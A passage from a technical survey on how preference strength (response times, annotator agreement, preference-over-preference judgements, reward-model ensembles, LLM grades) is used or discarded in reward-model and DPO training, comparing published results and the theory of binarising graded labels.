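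Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with simulated choices and response times, so they knew the true differences. They divided the comparisons into five groups with very different response speeds and trained small networks on 50 comparisons at a time. To measure strength separately from direction, they correlated the sizes of the model's predicted differences with those of the true differences. A correlation of 0 means the model has learned nothing about strength, and 1 is perfect. Each cell below gives this correlation, then the accuracy at predicting the preferred item.

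| Simulated annotators | Plain loss | ResponseRank within groups | ResponseRank ignoring groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 / 77.7% | 0.67 / 82.1% | 0.42 / 73.3% |
| Noisy choices and times | 0.53 / 76.9% | 0.68 / 80.8% | 0.38 / 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 / 76.3% | 0.56 / 77.7% | 0.33 / 69.9% |

Response times improved both measures within groups, but mixing the groups made the results worse than ignoring response times. The gain was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have tested most thoroughly against real decisions.

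### What happened with real annotators

MultiPref, the dataset of slight and clear preferences introduced earlier, also records how long annotators spent on each comparison. Four people judged every pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one annotator's preference per pair, chosen at random, and added preference strength from several sources. They repeated each run with 30 random seeds, far more than most of the experiments on training losses used. The table gives average scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2.

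| Source of strength | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random rankings | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| The annotator's own "slight" or "clear" | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Rankings based on real response times did no better than random rankings on either benchmark, and both kinds of ranking did worse than the plain loss. The researchers compared each annotator's response times only with that annotator's times on texts of similar length.

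They then checked whether annotators answered faster when agreement was stronger, using agreement as the best available stand-in for true strength. The typical correlation between response time and agreement within one annotator's work was only −0.08, and it shrank to −0.05 after they controlled for text length. Response time was much more closely related to text length, with a correlation of 0.47. The timer also included the time annotators spent rating several qualities and justifying their answers. A timer that stopped at the moment of choice might work better, but it would still include reading time.

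The human strength labels raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. ResponseRank can learn from a "slight" or "clear" label only by pairing it with the opposite label from the same annotator. Slight preferences were more common, so a third of the comparisons couldn't be paired and showed only which response the annotator preferred. The small gain therefore doesn't show that the labels contained little information.

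Agreement produced a much clearer gain of 3.0 points. To calculate it, Kaufmann and colleagues counted a clear preference as 1, a slight preference as 0.5 and a tie as 0. They then subtracted the total for one response from the total for the other and divided by four. Two clear votes and one slight vote for A, against one slight vote for B, give (2 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. This score still uses annotators' answers about strength. But changing the value of a slight vote to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference, so counting how many annotators preferred each response might work nearly as well.

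How the model uses agreement seems to matter too. Turning the same scores into soft labels improved on the plain loss by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. But ResponseRank did worse than the plain loss when the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores. Ranking only two comparisons at a time made it much less sensitive to errors in the scores.

Using annotator agreement as a measure of strength, the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the plain loss on RewardBench 2. But each pair needed four annotators instead of one, so the total number of labels was 2.8 times as large. A team with a fixed budget might do better to label more pairs with one annotator each. In the same experiments, increasing the training data from half of the pairs to all of them raised the plain loss's score by 6.4 points, although most of that gain came before the last fifth of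 the data was added.

### Asking which preference is clearer

An annotator who hardly ever says "much better" can still tell that one preference is clearer than another. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the annotator two pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair already known, and asking which pair has the bigger difference. This removes the thresholds between "slightly better" and "much better" that vary from person to person.

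The reward gap of the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap).

Current gaps of 2 and 1 give the same loss as a gap of 2 with a margin of 1. Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, which would make its gap negative. The margin changes as the model learns, so Chittepu and colleagues take it from a slowly updated copy of the model and keep it between 0 and 10.

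Each example trains the model only on the stronger of its two preferences. If developers pair preferences at random, a preference stronger than 90% of the others will be the stronger of its pair nine times as often as one stronger than only 10%. The method therefore gives strong preferences extra weight, much as the scaled loss does, as well as a margin.

In the experiments, these judgements all came from AI models. In the main test, Chittepu and colleagues calculated them from quality scores that AI models had given to responses in the UltraFeedback dataset. In a smaller test with 5,000 preferences, they asked GPT-4.1 which of two preferences was stronger. It called 7.9% of cases ties and otherwise agreed with the order implied by the UltraFeedback scores 75.4% of the time. This agreement is between AI judges, so it doesn't show how well either matches human judgement.

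The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO and used a reward model to compare its answers with those from ordinary DPO.

| Training method | Accuracy, main test | Win rate, main test | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 test | Win rate, GPT-4.1 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – | 62.8% | – |
| AI score difference as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| AI score difference as weight | 72.1% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 50.7% |
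| Preferences over preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

In the main test, comparing preferences did about as well as using the score differences directly, even though the model received only the order of those differences. In the GPT-4.1 test, comparing preferences did better by more than five percentage points. Accuracy at predicting preferences hardly improved in either test.

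Some of that five-point lead may come from extra training. The researchers made twice as many preference comparisons as there were preferences, which doubled the number of training steps. In the main test they also doubled the training of the other methods, and preferences over preferences still did better. They don't report doing this for the GPT-4.1 test. In another experiment, with only 7,500 preferences, their method had a win rate of 57% when every method used the same number of training steps, while using score differences as margins had a win rate of 60%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their method's win rate to 71%.

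Chittepu and colleagues also tried matching every preference with two weaker ones instead of pairing at random. Accuracy jumped to 80.0% in the main test, but the win rate fell to 57.8%. The strength judgements explain little of this increase in accuracy, since replacing them with random ones raised accuracy slightly further. Random judgements lowered win rates under both ways of pairing, so the original judgements contained some information useful for generating answers.

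This format would be a lot of work for human annotators. With two comparisons per preference, each preference appears in four comparisons on average, so people would have to read every pair of responses about four more times. They would also have to compare differences across unrelated prompts, such as a limerick that fails to rhyme and a slightly risky piece of medical advice. Which of these is the clearer case depends on whether "clearer" refers to size, confidence or importance.

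### Strength from ten reward models

In 2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* estimated preference strength in Anthropic's data using only the choice between two responses. It trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders and averaged their reward gaps for each pair. When a user asked for a singer's home address, a refusal scored an average of 9.16 higher than an answer that supplied one. The two questions about running routines mentioned earlier scored almost the same.

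Disagreement among the ten models would have been a poor measure of how weak a preference was. The standard deviation of their gaps was 0.22 for the running questions, which they agreed were nearly equal, and 0.99 for the home address, where they disagreed more about how much better the refusal was. Across the dataset, too, the models disagreed most about pairs with large average gaps in either direction.

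For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning the models on average gave a higher score to the response the annotator had rejected. To test whether negative gaps indicate wrong labels, the researchers had GPT-4 choose between the responses in a separate validation set. GPT-4's choice matched the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. These results are good evidence that the average gap can identify doubtful labels. But the test used GPT-4's choices, not human strength labels, so it provides little evidence about whether a gap of 6 means a preference twice as strong as a gap of 3.

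The researchers then used the ten models' average gap as a margin when training a new reward model, which is circular. Suppose people prefer A 73% of the time and the ten models have correctly learned a gap of 1. The new model subtracts 1 from its own gap before predicting the choice, so it needs a gap of 2 to predict 73%. If the ten models were right about every pair, the margin would double every gap and leave the order of the responses unchanged. Where the models were confidently wrong, the margin would reinforce the mistake.

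That may help explain why the margin worked better alongside a correction for doubtful labels. With the margin alone, the reward model began to overfit errors in the data, and late in reinforcement learning the assistant drifted rapidly from its starting point. Also reversing or softening the doubtful labels made training much steadier. The estimated strengths may have been more useful for finding mistakes than for setting margins.

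A single reward model can also give a range of possible scores instead of one number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to each rating a response might receive. If it gives A a 100% chance of a 7 and B a 100% chance of a 5, it predicts that A wins every time. If it gives A equal chances of a 9 or a 5, and B equal chances of a 7 or a 3, the averages are the same but A wins only 75% of the time. The model therefore separates the size of the difference from confidence about which response is better, which one strength label can't do. However, a wide spread could mean either that people disagree or that the model hasn't learned enough to predict the rating.

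### Strength graded by a language model

Developers can also ask a language model the usual question, "how much better?". INF-ORM's developers did this for their reward model and gave "slightly better", "better" and "much better" the values 1, 3 and 10. They call these values margins, but they multiply the loss by them, as in the scaled loss, rather than subtracting them from the reward gap. A "much better" pair therefore counts as much as ten "slightly better" ones, compared with three in NVIDIA's version. In the invented example with a true gap of 1 and two levels of strength, raising the weight on "much better" from 3 to 10 raises the learned gap from 1.2 to 1.4.

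A language model is cheap and doesn't get tired, but the same biases affect every label it gives. If it overvalues long answers, it will repeatedly label padded answers "much better", and the loss will give those mistakes the most weight. Chittepu and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to ignore length and the order of the preferences, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that it did. Running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, would reveal position bias, but detecting length bias would require a separate check against human judgements.

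### Choosing between the sources

| Source | Extra cost | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Almost none | Difficulty of the choice, reading time and personal speed | Long texts look like weak preferences, and careless clicks look like strong ones |
| Agreement between annotators | Several labels per pair | How one-sided the vote is | A bias that annotators share looks like a strong preference |
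| Preferences over preferences | Reading each pair several more times | Which difference seems larger | People may compare size, confidence or importance |
| Several reward models | Training each model | What the models learned from the direction labels | Confident mistakes get large margins |
| A language model's grade | One query per pair | That model's opinion | The model's biases affect every label |

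Only human annotators can add new information about what people prefer. Ten reward models can spread the information in the direction labels more evenly across similar pairs, but they can't recover a strong preference that no annotator's choice revealed. A language model adds knowledge from outside the dataset, which may help with facts but is less reliable for matters of taste.

Developers could test model-based estimates of strength without collecting new labels. They could hide the strength of some human labels in HelpSteer3-Preference, then estimate it with a language model and with several reward models trained on other pairs. The better method is the one whose estimates are closer to the hidden labels. Splitting the results by response length would show whether a model overestimates strength when the preferred response is longer. A fair test of response time would need new data, with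 a timer that stops when the annotator picks a response.

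## When is it better to discard strength?

Discarding strength is better when strong labels are no more accurate than weak ones. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang prove that in that case, given enough comparisons, a simple majority vote ranks items more reliably than adding up graded labels. But strong labels from real annotators are usually more accurate than weak ones. Some developers leave strength out of the training loss but still use it to choose which pairs to train on.

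### Why a majority vote can beat graded labels

Suppose many annotators compare the same two items, A and B, on a scale with four levels of strength. The counting method scores each label from 1 to 4, adds the scores favouring A, subtracts those favouring B, and ranks A first if the total is positive. The binarised version counts every label as +1 or −1, which makes it a majority vote.

Graded labels seem to have an obvious advantage. If one person strongly prefers A and another slightly prefers B, the majority vote is tied but the graded total favours A. To show that this intuition can fail, Xu and colleagues assume that the chance of label *k* is proportional to

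e^(φ(±γ) + ψ(|k|)),

where γ is the true difference between the items. The sign is plus for labels that favour A and minus for labels that favour B. The function φ controls how the true difference affects direction, and ψ controls how common each level of strength is. With φ(γ) = γ/2, the direction follows the Bradley-Terry model.

They then compare the two methods by their signal-to-noise ratio:

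ratio = (average label)² / variance of the labels.

The number of comparisons needed for a given reliability is roughly proportional to one divided by this ratio. If A wins 70% of comparisons and all four levels are equally common, the calculation is:

| | Binary labels | Graded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average label | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 |
| Average squared label | 1 | (1 + 4 + 9 + 16) / 4 = 7.5 |
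| Variance | 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 | 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 |
| Ratio | 0.190 | 0.154 |

Graded labels therefore need about 24% more comparisons to match binary ones. The increase is larger for easy pairs, at 56% when A wins 90% of the time. It also depends on how annotators spread their answers across the levels. With four levels, it is largest when 80% of answers are at the weakest level and 20% are at the strongest, which raises it to 67% in the 70% example.

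The theorem also covers rankings of many items. As the number of comparisons grows, the binary method's error rate becomes negligible relative to the graded method's. With few comparisons, graded labels can look better, but that is because ties count as failures in the proof. After two comparisons in the 70% example, the majority vote is right 49% of the time and tied 42%, while the graded total is right 65% of the time and tied 10%. If we break ties with a coin toss, both methods are right exactly 70% of the time.

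### The assumption behind the theorem

In this model, the true difference between two items affects only the direction of a label. An annotator is equally likely to say "much better" whether the items are nearly equal or very different, and whether the choice is right or wrong. Strength therefore carries no information about the true difference, so no method could use it to improve on the majority vote.

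To see when the result reverses, let the lead at each level be the share of labels that favour the better item minus the share that favour the worse one. Graded counting has the higher ratio when

(average of strength × lead)² / (average of strength²) > (average lead)².

The left side is smaller if the lead is the same at every level, because the square of an average is less than the average of the squares whenever the values vary. It is larger if the lead grows in proportion to strength.

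Graded counting is better than discarding strength even if the stronger labels are only slightly more accurate than the weaker ones. Suppose two equally common levels are numbered 1 and 2, and the weaker labels are right 60% of the time. Graded counting is then better if the stronger labels are right more than about 64% of the time.

Llama 2's labels easily meet this condition, since its helpfulness model predicted 54.7% of choices at the weakest level and 80.7% at the strongest. If we treat the four accuracies as belonging to one pair and assume the levels are equally common, the ratio is 0.157 for graded labels and 0.113 for binary ones. Binary labels would then need 39% more comparisons. This estimate is rough because Meta's levels covered different pairs and a reward model's predictions can be wrong.

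The threshold model leads to the same conclusion for a single pair. In the invented example with a true difference of 1 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, binary labels need 22% more comparisons than graded ones.

Xu and colleagues motivate their model with basketball scores, film ratings and AI ratings of chatbot answers. In all three, extreme differences are rarer than small ones. This supports their choice of how common each level of strength should be, but it doesn't test whether strength is independent of the true difference. Testing that in basketball would mean checking whether a strong team typically beats a weak team by the same margin as it beats an equal one.

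### Simulations and film ratings

In their main simulations, Xu and colleagues ranked 10 or 20 items using 100 to 500 comparisons of every pair and five levels of strength. They tried four versions of φ and two of ψ, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Binary labels gave fewer ranking errors in every setting. Because all the data came from their own model, the results confirm the mathematics but not the assumption about strength.

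For their test on real data, the researchers used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They kept films with at least 200 ratings and treated the difference between one person's ratings of two films as a graded comparison, leaving out ties. For each pair of films, they used 70% of the comparisons to decide which film people preferred, then predicted the direction of the other 30%. Over 100 random splits, the majority vote predicted better than the sum of the rating differences (t = 18.6).

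That is strong evidence of a difference, but a t-statistic doesn't measure how large the difference is. The test also favours the majority vote, because it scores only the direction of the held-out comparisons. If 60 viewers prefer film B by one star and 40 prefer film A by three stars, the majority vote picks B and the sum picks A. The majority vote will match the preferences of about 60% of new viewers and the sum about 40%, even though A has the higher average rating. Which film should come first depends on whether the goal is to satisfy more people or to raise the average rating.

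### Why the theorem doesn't settle reward training

Reward training differs from vote counting because most pairs in a preference dataset have too few labels for a meaningful vote, and because a training loss doesn't have to add strength labels together as if they were the numbers 1 to 4. The ordinal loss of Afsharrad and colleagues, for example, learns the thresholds from the data.

Liu and colleagues also found that ties can help in their work on ordinal feedback, but they reached the opposite conclusion about strength for reward models. They trained models on binary, three-level and five-level labels, and on the exact preference probabilities from which they had sampled those labels. Across five runs per setting, finer feedback improved learning, both on data like the training set and on different data. But their sampled labels depended on the true preference, so strength was informative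 by design. The two results are compatible because each follows from its researchers' assumptions about strength.

### How Llama 3 used its strength labels

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin from the reward model's loss because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". We would expect this if strength labels mainly help a reward model learn the gaps in quality between responses faster. Meta gives no figures, so we can't tell how small the benefit had become.

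Meta's annotators still chose among four levels of strength. The weakest changed from "negligibly better / unsure" to "marginally better", so it no longer explicitly included uncertainty. Meta then trained both the reward model and the assistant only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better", and discarded pairs with similar responses.

Llama 3 discarded strength in the loss but used it to select the data. This selection may also have made the margin less useful. Llama 2's small margins gave the top two levels similar weight at the start of training. The weights differed most between those levels and the weaker labels, which Llama 3 no longer trained on.

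Some comparisons in the data had no strength label. Annotators could also improve the response they had chosen, and Meta then ranked the edited version above the original without one.

Anthropic dropped only its weakest level of preference before training on binary labels. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, describes a human dataset in which about 18% of labels were "slightly better". Its developers binarised the data and treated those labels like all the others, so strength affected neither the loss nor which comparisons were used.

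### Filtering relies on strength more than weighting does

If strength turns out to be noise, dropping weak labels can do more harm than putting strength in the loss, even though it may seem more cautious. The table shows why, using the signal-to-noise ratio per label collected in the counting example. Discarded labels count as zero, and all four levels are equally common.

| Labels counted | Every level 70% accurate | Llama 2's accuracy at each level |
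|---|---|---|
| All, direction only | 0.190 | 0.113 |
| Top three levels, direction only | 0.136 | 0.132 |
| Top two levels, direction only | 0.087 | 0.131 |
| All, weighted 1 to 4 | 0.154 | 0.157 |

If strength is noise, Llama 3's rule throws away half of the useful labels and cuts the ratio by more than half, while weighting lowers it much less. If accuracy rises with strength, as it did for Llama 2, both approaches beat a plain vote, but weighting helps more. This calculation is about votes, so it leaves out the computing time that filtering saves by training a model on fewer pairs.

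Filtering also changes the gaps a reward model learns. In the invented threshold example, a model given only the "much better" labels trains on 50 votes for A to every 12 for B, so it learns a gap of 1.4, although the true gap is 1.

### Selecting pairs by estimated gaps

Most recent research on filtering estimates strength with AI models instead of asking annotators. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors in preference labels make a model learn gaps that are too small, and that selecting pairs with large gaps compensates for this. Its method, BeeS, combines the gap from a separate reward model with the gap from a small model trained with DPO, and gives a pair low priority if either gap is small.

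They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest reward model gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
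| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with gaps near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs on all three datasets, which supports filtering out near-ties. Training on the pairs BeeS selected also beat training on the full dataset by a wide margin on two datasets. On Anthropic's data it did not, though with 400 test prompts the difference of less than two points could be chance. Anthropic had already removed its weakest preferences, which may have left less to gain from filtering.

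The worst results came from pairs with negative gaps, where the reward model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. Many of these pairs may be mislabeled. Human strength labels can't identify these errors, because an annotator who picks the worse response may call it "much better". Some of the benefit of model-based filtering may therefore come from removing mislabeled pairs, and filtering on human strength would only partly reproduce that benefit.

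Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that a model has little to learn from a pair with a large gap if it already shares that preference. They subtract the size of the gap in the model being trained from the size of the gap in a separate reward model, and keep the 40% of pairs with the highest results. Training on these pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 percentage points on AlpacaEval for the two models they tested.

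Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps according to a preference-trained model, because they are the hardest. In Deng and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, pairs with near-zero gaps of this kind gave a win rate of 77.1%, compared with 89.8% for those with the largest gaps.

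Pairs with the widest reward gap may not be ideal, even for developers who want clear preferences. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes generating 200 responses to each prompt and pairing them by reward. Pairs with small gaps performed poorly, but pairing a response two standard deviations above the average with one two below it usually worked better than pairing the best with the worst. For one Llama model, the improvement was about three percentage points.

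### Using weak preferences without comparing the responses

A weak preference can still be useful if its preferred response is a good example to copy. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) grouped pairs into three levels of difficulty by the difference between the AI ratings of the two responses, then trained models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each level. Performance fell as the difference shrank. One possible reason is that DPO on two similar responses can make both less likely.

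They then used DPO only for pairs with larger rating differences, starting with the largest. For the closest pairs, about a tenth of the dataset, they trained the model to imitate the preferred response and ignored the rejected one. With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but the Arena Hard win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Imitation on the closest pairs also beat discarding them on AlpacaEval.

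When Pang and colleagues set the cut-off so that they used imitation for about half of the pairs, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 3.8%. Imitation would also be a poor choice for many of Anthropic's weakest comparisons, because crowdworkers used the small buttons when both responses were bad. A developer would need to know both that the two responses were close and that the preferred one was good, but a strength label shows only that they were close.

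### What filtering on human labels has shown

There is little direct evidence on filtering by human strength labels. Meta doesn't report how Llama 3 would have performed with the weaker preferences included. The closest test is in OpenAI's summarisation work, where keeping low-confidence labels worked better than dropping them. That test involved a reward model, so the problem with DPO on similar responses didn't arise.

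*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) started with 673 usable preferences that weren't ties and kept only the 291 labelled "much better". Its model predicted 72.8% of those choices, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge. But training and testing both used only these pairs, so the result doesn't show whether the other 382 would have helped, or how well the model handles close calls, which made up more than half of the 673 preferences.
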